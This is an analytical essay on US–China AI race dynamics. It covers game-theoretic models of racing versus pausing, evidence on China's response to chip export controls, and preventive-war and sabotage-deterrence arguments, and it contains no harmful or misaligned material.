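Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a simpler decision. Two countries are trying to build superintelligence, and each must either race or pause. A country that pauses takes every precaution, which makes its AI completely safe (*s* = 1) but slows it down. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85, so its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Four other quantities matter:

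- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, including its compute and research.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely receives 1, and the loser receives 1 − *W*.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of the AI, which both countries pay. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The more there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

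The expected payoff for country *i*, with *j* as its rival, is:

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

Racing is worth an extra 0.15 of capability against a rival that pauses. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ, with *s* at its racing value of 0.85. A country then prefers to pause:

- against a rival that pauses, if *C* ≥ *WQ*(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1
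- against a rival that races, if *C* ≥ *sWQ*(exp(*B*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1

Both thresholds rise with *Q*, so a country that expects to lose needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause. Combining the two countries' choices gives four possible situations:

- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause.
- In Preemption, both race, even if they know that this is dangerous.
- In Trust, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Either outcome can last.
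- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

### Comparing parity with a wide gap

Roussel and colleagues map these situations but don't compare the chance of catastrophe at different gaps, though their formulas allow that comparison. The calculations below use *W* = 1 (the winner takes everything), σ = 0.1 and *C* = 2. With these values, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, counting a safe defeat as zero.

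At parity, each country receives these payoffs:

| A country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

In the game called Trust, pausing is slightly better than racing if the rival pauses, but racing is better by a wider margin if the rival races. Each country will therefore pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that the other will. The chance of catastrophe is either zero or 15 percent.

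With a gap of 0.3, the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice, so it pauses regardless of what the laggard does. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from about 5 to 18 percent and its expected payoff from 0.05 to 0.10. A catastrophe happens only if the laggard wins and then loses control, which has a probability of about 2.7 percent (18 percent times 15 percent).

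The wide gap is therefore safer than parity unless the chance that both countries pause at parity is greater than about 82 percent. At that level, the remaining 18 percent chance of a race gives parity the same 2.7 percent chance of catastrophe as the wide gap.

Intermediate gaps are worse than small or large ones. When the gap is between about 0.03 and 0.17, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to let the laggard race alone, so both race and the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. The table also gives the lead in months, assuming full precautions would take a year longer than racing.

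| Gap (Δ) | Lead, if precautions add 12 months | What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Both pause or both race | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | 8 months | Both race | 15% |
| 0.2 | 16 months | Leader pauses, laggard races | 5.7% |
| 0.3 | 24 months | Leader pauses, laggard races | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 40 months | Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.4% |

With these assumptions, both countries would race at today's lead of seven months. They would still race if precautions added anywhere from about six to 33 months, which covers the one or two years that Amodei wants for safety work. The leader pauses alone only if its lead is at least about 15 percent longer than the delay. The conversion is crude, since it also assumes that luck can make up for more months when precautions take longer. But it suggests that extending a lead from seven months to nine would achieve little,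 while extending it to 24 could achieve a lot.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody has measured *C* or *W*, and the comparison changes with both. These results keep σ at 0.1:

| *C* | *W* | Chance of catastrophe at parity | Chance of catastrophe at a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 15% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 or 15% | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 or 15% | 0 |
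| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

When the winner takes everything, parity can be safer than a gap of 0.3 only if *C* is between about 1.6 and 3.9. If *C* is lower, evenly matched rivals always race, and if it is higher, the laggard pauses even when it is far behind. So in this model the case for parity depends on governments fearing a catastrophe moderately and being very likely to trust each other.

A government that took the possibility of human extinction seriously would presumably set *C* far above 10, and the size of the gap would then hardly matter. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing polls, new safety institutes, warnings from researchers and the declaration 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. But most of this evidence predates the current US administration, and Trump doesn't share these fears.

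Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 percent risk themselves. They put the usual survey median for human extinction at around 5 percent, but used a higher figure to cover other disasters too, such as a permanent loss of control, after surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. *The New Indian Express* mistakenly calls the 15 percent figure a survey median.

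In the model, this number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed a country gains from it. Modeling a shortcut that saved little time but added a lot of danger would require separate numbers, and the thresholds would change.

### What would stop the laggard from racing alone

An opinion article in The New Indian Express uses this model to criticise Amodei's plan to slow down while restricting China's access to chips. According to the article, a laggard that is racing alone stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply won't make it stop.

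When *C* is 2 and the winner takes everything, the laggard never pauses, however wide the gap. A wider gap can even make the laggard race. When *C* is 4, it pauses at a gap of 0.3 but races at 0.5, because pausing at the wider gap would leave it almost no chance of winning.

But greater fear isn't the only thing that can end this situation. At a gap of 0.3, with σ at 0.1, the laggard pauses if:

*C* ≥ 4.93*W* − 1

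If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), *C* has to rise from 2 to about 3.9. Reducing *W* to about 0.6 while *C* stays at 2 works just as well. A government could reduce *W* by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI, or by making sure that the loser could still defend itself. According to the article, American officials push *W* to its maximum when they describe winning as everything.

Greater uncertainty can also lead the laggard to pause. If σ doubles to 0.2, the laggard pauses at a gap of 0.3 even with *C* at 2 and *W* at 1.

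A smaller gap also ends the laggard's solo race, but dangerously, because the leader starts racing too once the gap falls below about 0.17. Both countries can pause only when the gap is below about 0.03, and even then they may not. Helping China catch up would take the gap through the range between these two values, where both countries race unless they have already agreed to pause.

Restricting chips can still reduce the danger without persuading anyone to pause, because the laggard's chance of winning falls from 18 to about 3 percent as the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.5. The US government would be relying on China to lose the race, with no guarantee that China would become more careful.

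### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play a simple AI race, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so games averaged nine rounds.

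The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or shared it if tied. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

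The experiment supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People didn't play Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The finding in the paper's title came from a later, exploratory analysis. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. In the fullest version of the analysis, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113).

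The effect of a lead also depended on recent choices. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates imply that a larger lead slightly increased the odds of the player choosing Unsafe again. The opponent's behaviour was a more reliable predictor than the lead. When the players were level and both had chosen Safe until then, seeing the opponent choose Unsafe raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by more than 80 percent.

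The rules gave players who expected to lose another reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe every round for the higher payment without risk. In a real AI race, a catastrophe could harm both countries no matter which one caused it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, and it provides little evidence of how they would act if their recklessness endangered everyone.

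In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI language models play the same game. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some could recall the rules but couldn't reliably keep track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about human strategy.

### What the models leave out

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with a gap of 0.3 pauses even if *C* is zero, because it is so likely to win anyway that a 15 percent risk of ruining its victory isn't worth taking. Yet US companies kept racing while they were well ahead of China. The lead may still be too short, or American leaders may think the risk is much lower than 15 percent, but US companies also keep racing because they compete with each other. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections and rivalries within a country can override its long-term interests.

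The countries in the model also choose only once. Real governments can watch each other, punish broken promises and change course after an accident. They have options between racing and pausing, such as spending more on safety without slowing down much. Other countries could join the race, which would probably increase the risk, judging from Armstrong and colleagues' results with more teams. Two governments may also disagree about the danger, but the model uses the same *C* for both.

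The models also treat the gap as fixed, although a US slowdown would probably slow China too. And they leave out sabotage and war, so a gap that looks safe in the models may still be dangerous.

The wide gap can be safer even without the assumption that a pause removes all risk. If an AI built with full precautions still had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the countries' choices did not change, the risk at a gap of 0.3 would rise from 2.7 to 6.8 percent. The wide gap would still be safer unless the chance of both countries pausing at parity was above 82 percent.

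A more important assumption is that the race ends when someone wins. If the laggard finished its own system later, and the leader could neither stop it nor protect people from it, the chance of catastrophe with a gap of 0.3 would be 15 percent, because the laggard would always build an unsafe system eventually. If both sides raced at parity, they would build two unsafe systems, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 28 percent. Parity would then be safer if the chance of a mutual pause were above 46 percent, instead of 82 percent. The countries might also choose differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides generally take fewer precautions when the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side's precautions protect it from only part of the danger.

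## How China responds to being behind

In some of the models, a laggard takes more risks as long as it still has a chance of winning. Critics of a large US lead argue that China will behave this way, racing harder the further behind it falls or the harder the United States works to keep it behind.

China could respond in several ways, with different effects on risk. If it spent more on training advanced models, it would build a dangerous system sooner and the lead would shrink. If it replaced US chips with its own, the lead might not change for years, but export controls would eventually stop working. If it turned against cooperation, an agreement to slow down would become less likely even if Chinese models got no better.

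Most of the evidence is about China's response to the measures that keep the lead wide, especially export controls, rather than to the lead itself. Chinese officials regularly denounce the controls, while state media describe the capability gap as almost closed.

### More money for AI

Chinese technology companies have sharply increased their spending. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, spent 84.7 billion yuan on capital investments in the first half of 2026, more than the roughly 79 billion it spent in all of 2025. In the third quarter it spent another 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), which Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports was 527 percent more than a year earlier.

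The increase in computing power was probably much smaller than the increase in spending. In late 2025 Tencent said that a chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, so it may have spent little that year because few chips were available. Its executives also told investors that equipment prices were high in 2026.

Even after such increases, Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, Chan told Congress. The Chinese government has set up a $138 billion national venture capital fund, but one of its main targets is robots and other physical uses of AI, which do little to help China build the most capable model.

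The companies have ordinary commercial reasons to spend. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new data centres were mainly for launching AI businesses. Its cloud revenue grew 35 percent in a year, and its AI office assistant, WorkBuddy, passed 10 million daily users, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 without any restrictions on their chips. Since spending rose in both countries, the rise in China is poor evidence that being behind or under export controls led Chinese companies to spend more.

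### Replacing US chips

China's shift to domestic AI chips is easier to connect to the controls. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market. By 2025, Chinese chips made up 41 percent of it, and Huawei sold about half of those. Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026, and its Chinese rival Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips.

Market share overstates the growth in China's chip production. If Nvidia sold 90 chips for every 10 Chinese ones, and export controls cut its sales to about 14, Chinese chips would have roughly 41 percent of the market without any increase in production. But Chinese production is growing too, and SMIC and other chipmakers aim to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years.

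Chinese chipmakers have to make advanced chips with older lithography machines because export controls keep the best ones out of China. The older machines need several passes to print the finest patterns, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the more advanced kind of machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity than comparable US systems.

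Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. He thinks the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei and chipmaking machines, and the Biden administration's controls of 2022 and 2023, sharply accelerated the effort. China's latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, particularly in semiconductors.

### What China was doing before the controls

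China wanted its own chip industry long before the US restricted its access to AI chips. The state founded the chipmaker Hua Hong in the 1990s, and in 2014 the government set a goal of leading the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. By 2019 Huawei had designed an AI chip for a manufacturing process as advanced as the one used for the chip Nvidia began selling in 2020, but Huawei relied on a Taiwanese company to make it.

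Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case against blaming US export controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he points out that China came to dominate solar cells and became a leader in electric cars without any such controls on those industries. In some cases American companies helped. Tesla's Shanghai factory buys more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now also serve its Chinese competitors.

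Allen also cites a 2024 Bernstein Research review of China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips. He reads it as showing that the complexity of each technology and the state of its market predicted China's progress better than the severity of US controls did. If controls were the main cause of that progress, China should have advanced most where controls were tightest.

But Allen accepts that US pressure made China want independence more. He dates the turning point to April 2018, when Washington used export controls against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Afterwards, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance in his speeches, and Beijing told local governments to do everything they could for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began to replace its American equipment, a project that involved more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US controls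 applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting out of fear of future ones.

The YMTC case weakens the claim that the 2022 controls started the race for chips, but it supports the broader claim that US pressure encourages such a race. A company may begin replacing American technology as soon as it sees what Washington has done to another company.

Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, draws a different conclusion from the same history. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argues that Beijing had considered reliance on American technology too risky since 2018, so selling it more chips would not have changed its plans. He says China typically buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the foreign seller. Chhabra helped make the policy of limiting chip sales and works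 for a company that lobbies for it, but the solar and car industries fit his description fairly well.

The evidence suggests that US pressure since 2018 made Chinese companies and officials more determined to replace American chips, though nobody can observe how China would have acted without the export controls. It is much less clear whether they are replacing those chips sooner as a result, because the controls also took away machines, parts and training that Chinese factories would have used.

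### Wanting to race and being able to

A country can be more determined to build advanced AI and still build it more slowly. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem" and that the ban on advanced chips was. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud business, called computing resources the most severe problem and expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term.

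Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they had to train on a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China. Suppose the controls made a company determined enough to increase its computing power by half. If it needed twice as much to get the same results, it would still have only three-quarters of the effective computing power it would have had without the controls. If it needed four times as much, it would have three-eighths.

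Spending more can't easily make up for a shortage of chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies and state media describe the effect of the latest controls differently. Washington announced its restrictions on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026. The next day, experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said such measures would not curb China's steady progress in AI. A day later, Lau told Tencent's investors that the restrictions had reduced the computing power available and that its next model might take longer. Tencent had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem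 that would worry its shareholders, though it might have wanted an excuse for a delay.

Lau was more optimistic about using Chinese chips to run models than to train them. He said they could already run models well and that all Chinese companies would probably rely on them eventually. Tencent expects the new restrictions to speed up that change, according to HK01. The restrictions may therefore delay Tencent's next model but also bring forward the time when Washington can no longer cause such delays.

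Which of those effects matters more depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the controls set China's best models back by six months but lead China to become self-sufficient in chips in 2032 instead of 2036. If dangerous systems first appear in 2029, the United States will have a longer lead, and China will not yet be self-sufficient. If they appear in 2034, China may already have all the chips it needs, and the controls will have shortened the US lead. Chhabra expects AI to transform national security within a few years, so he cares most about the early delay. Chan, who thinks controls can slow China but not stop it in the long run, wants Washington to put most of its effort into strengthening American AI instead.

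### What happened when Washington loosened the controls

If export controls make China race, loosening them should make it race less. The second Trump administration provided a rough test when it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule capped exports to China at half the number of chips sold for use in the United States and required independent laboratories to test the chips, while chips shipped to China through the United States faced a 25 percent tariff.

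Beijing pressed ahead anyway. It published the Five-Year Plan with its "extraordinary measures" two months later, and it kept most of the permitted chips out of the country. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of them for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should use Chinese chips to run their models where possible. Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that analysts think Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

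By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington's licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

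Chinese technology companies wanted American chips much more than their government did. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia chip that complied with US rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Their AI spending also rose that year, as Tencent's accounts show.

China kept working to replace American chips even after Washington offered to sell it more, so the simple prediction failed. This is only weak evidence that controls have no effect on Chinese effort, because the loosening was small and Beijing had little reason to believe it would last. Washington still banned Nvidia's newest chips and the best chipmaking machines, so China had as much reason as before to make its own. Within a year, the United States had closed off much of the overseas computing that Chinese companies rented, and Trump was saying he wanted to sell China only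 less advanced chips.

Beijing also kept out most of the chips, so nobody found out what Chinese companies would have done with plenty of them. Higher spending in 2026 isn't clear evidence either, because loosening the controls could raise spending simply by letting companies buy more chips, even if it made everyone feel less threatened. Chip factories also take years to build, and companies don't abandon them halfway because a rule has changed.

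Another possibility, consistent with Allen's account of ZTE, is that the controls made China more determined and that lifting them can't undo this, because Beijing now knows that Washington can cut off supplies at any time. Critics could then be right that the controls caused a race for chips but wrong that lifting them would end it. Allen believes that no change in US policy would persuade China to give up on making its own chipmaking equipment.

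### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about reaching human-level AI first, as Chan told Congress, and both a 2017 national plan and the more recent "AI Plus" programme reflect that priority. Their push for chips is therefore not necessarily a race for superintelligence. Alibaba and DeepSeek both talk about building human-level AI, but Chan considers them exceptions in the industry.

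The chips in Hong Kong are the best evidence for Chan's view. Beijing kept out 600,000 H200s, nearly half as many chips as the 1.25 million that Huawei and Cambricon planned for 2026, and the H200 has capabilities that Chinese chips still can't match. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world within a few years would have had strong reason to let the chips in. Beijing instead accepted slower training for now to build a stronger chip industry.

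Beijing may have given up less than that comparison suggests, because Chinese companies could use some of their allowance in data centres abroad. It might also have worried about the security of American chips or been holding out for better ones. These explanations would make its decision less surprising, but a government desperate to catch up would probably have taken the chips anyway.

China's focus on practical uses may partly result from the controls. Chan attributes it to government priorities and a lack of computing power and money. A company that can't train the largest models has good reason to make smaller ones efficient and sell them widely. If the controls were lifted, some of these companies might try harder to reach the frontier. Easing the controls could therefore intensify the race for superintelligence, even if it reduced competition over chips.

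Chinese leaders might change their priorities and race to build superintelligence if AI started improving itself quickly, or if they came to share American officials' view that whoever wins AI wins everything. China would then have fewer chips than the United States, but its large chip industry already follows a national plan, so it could redirect resources faster than its current policy implies. For now, that policy gives little support to the claim that China will respond to every increase in the US lead by trying harder to build superintelligence.

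### How Beijing received a proposal to slow down

The political response has been more hostile than the technical one. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 asked the world to slow AI development and Washington to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists some of his requests: no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

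Chinese officials and state media paid most attention to the second half of the essay. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay the next day as a veiled call to contain China and a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. Chen Yixin, a senior security official, came closer than most to objecting to the lead itself when he published his own essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

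Some Chinese commentators objected even to the idea of slowing down. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who argued that a company that finds it harder to keep its lead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would actually slow down, because each wants to keep developing AI while the others stop. Two months later, Anthropic postponed its next model, a small counterexample that was unlikely to persuade Chinese sceptics.

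Ma's suspicion would be reasonable even without export controls. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, and the longer its lead, the greater the disadvantage China would accept by agreeing. But Amodei proposed a slowdown and tighter controls together, so the reaction doesn't show how Beijing would have responded to a slowdown alone. In a syndicated article that NDTV republished, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures", and that mutual political trust has to come first.

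Public statements like these are partly bargaining, and they weren't a refusal to talk. Guo also called for countries to work together on AI, and the two governments were still planning talks around a summit on 24 September. The hostility seems to have made cooperation harder for Washington without ruling it out.

It grew in November, when the United States restricted remote access to chips, one of the measures Amodei had asked for. The rule gave existing data centres that serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain licences, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo called the rule economic coercion. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry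 threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed.

China has strong countermeasures other than building better AI. It supplies many of the rare earths used in missiles, drones and other advanced products, and NDTV reports that Xi has already used them to make Trump retreat from very high tariffs and to block a rule that would have extended US sanctions to many more Chinese companies. American data centres also depend on Chinese components, and Beijing could narrow the gap by restricting those components to slow the United States down.

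## Sabotage, preventive attack and the abuse of dominance

Restricting components would be a fairly mild way for China to slow the United States down. If Chinese leaders believed that AI would soon give the United States lasting military superiority, they might consider sabotaging or bombing US data centres. US leaders might consider doing the same to a Chinese project that was about to catch up. If one side won without a war, it could use its power to coerce other countries or its own people.

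### Why a country might fight before it becomes weaker

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that countries may still fight because of a commitment problem, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows when this happens. A country that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

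Suppose two countries would each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed 20 percent of what was at stake. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. Now suppose the first country's chance of winning is about to rise to 90 percent. It could then expect 72 percent from a war and wouldn't settle for less, which would leave its rival with at most 28 percent. The rival does better by fighting today, when it can still expect 40 percent. Both would be better off with a lasting even split than with a war today, but nobody could hold the first country to a promise to keep it.

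Let *S* be the rise in the stronger country's chance of winning and *d* the share of the prize that war destroys. If both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one attacks when:

*S*(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the example, 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. The shift in power needed to cause a war rises quickly with the cost of fighting:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning above which the declining country attacks |
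|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 40% | 67 percentage points |
| 50% or more | No shift is large enough |

A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half of what either values, so by Powell's condition neither should start one, however fast power is shifting. A cyberattack on a data centre would destroy much less. But the condition applies only if the attack settles the dispute for good, and a cyberattack might only delay the rival by a few months.

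The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. A country that rises over 20 years can make concessions throughout that time to keep its rival from attacking, but one that rises over six months can offer only six months of concessions, and its promises about later years aren't believable. A fast shift also gives the rival less time to strengthen its own forces. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, concedes that the shift his condition requires seems very large, partly because countries can usually offset some of it by spending more on weapons. China, for example, could respond to a growing US lead by building more nuclear missiles instead of attacking.

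Rulers may also care more about keeping power than about their country's welfare. Powell describes how a ruling faction might choose war over a settlement if winning would help it stay in office. A Chinese government that expected US dominance to lead to its overthrow might take risks that were not in China's interest as a whole.

### How much a lead could be worth in war

In Situational Awareness (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war. He predicts that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks the lead could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq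 lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

If a century of progress took ten years, each year of lead would be worth ten years of military technology, and a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's advantage over Iraq. A lead of seven months would be worth about six years. It would be worth 20 years only if military technology advanced 34 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI improved itself very rapidly, because superhuman hackers might disable an enemy's armed forces before anyone had built new weapons.

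Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War can't show what would happen to a country that has them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani agree that a country with such capabilities could have unrivalled power to threaten others, but they leave open whether AI will provide them.

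*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) summarises Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Fearon's essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), whose contributors debate whether AI will change the nuclear balance at all. Rendall and colleagues think predicting what superintelligence could do is close to hopeless, and liken such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

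Sceptics point out that even a brilliant weapon design has to go through procurement and production. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition already had its better weapons in the field, but a US lead in AI would become a military lead only after factories had built large numbers of new weapons. China is very good at building things. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in the decade before he wrote, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If production took two years, a country seven months behind in AI might have similar designs long before its rival had finished building the first generation of weapons. Hacking is the main exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured.

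The military value of today's lead is therefore probably small, and it could become large only if AI sped up research enormously or made cyberattacks decisive. But fear of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if the advantage isn't real. Rendall and colleagues warn that governments worried about a disarming first strike might be quick to use force in a crisis.

### The trap in racing for a decisive lead

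Aschenbrenner recommends that the United States stay well ahead because superintelligence would be so powerful. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that this reasoning is self-defeating. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, the United States would have a strong reason to race, but China would have an equally strong reason to stop it by force. Racing would also raise the risk of losing control of the technology. Even if the United States avoided both dangers, it would have created a power that could threaten its own democracy.

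Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that a race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control. In their view, Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States build superintelligence without attacking first, and that the United States could then intimidate China into accepting American rules, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses.

If superintelligence would be decisive, China has a reason to attack before the US builds it. Aschenbrenner can't reply that China won't notice, because he expects Beijing to recognise the importance of AI and make an extraordinary effort to compete. He could reply that US nuclear weapons would deter an attack, or that a race is inevitable and losing it would be worse. The deterrence argument is strong today, but it would weaken if Chinese leaders believed they were about to lose their own nuclear deterrent,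 because waiting would then leave them defenceless.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any rival project that might achieve it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

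*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how this kind of deterrence might develop. A government might threaten sabotage because it fears that its rival will succeed in building powerful AI, or that the rival will lose control of a misaligned system. It could begin with cyberattacks, move on to corrupting the rival's models, and finally destroy data centres or chip supply chains. If the threats worked, both countries would avoid provocative projects without any sabotage taking place. Such deterrence might arise by default, since each government can make threats without the other's consent.

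If the arrangement held, it would reduce the danger from a large US lead, because neither country could turn a lead into dominance. It would also give both countries more time for safety work. But each government would need to know when a rival project was becoming dangerous and have some way to stop it.

Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, so a foreign government might not be able to distinguish a training run for a dangerous system from one for a better office assistant. Research on war suggests that this kind of uncertainty is dangerous. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* presents Monteiro's work with Alexandre Debs on countries that can invest in a large increase in military power. If rivals can see what a country is investing in, it holds back, because it knows they would attack before the investment made it stronger. In their model, preventive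 war over such an investment can happen only if rivals are unsure whether the country is making it.

AI also fits this model imperfectly because companies develop it mainly to make money. A government can cancel a missile programme to avoid being attacked, but it would find it much harder to stop its largest companies from improving their most profitable products, especially if it didn't think those products were weapons.

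Stopping a project could be difficult too. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. A company that lost a data centre could restore its models from copies elsewhere and continue work on other chips, so an attacker might have to hit many sites or attack repeatedly. Bombing the data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government doing that to stop a seemingly harmless activity.

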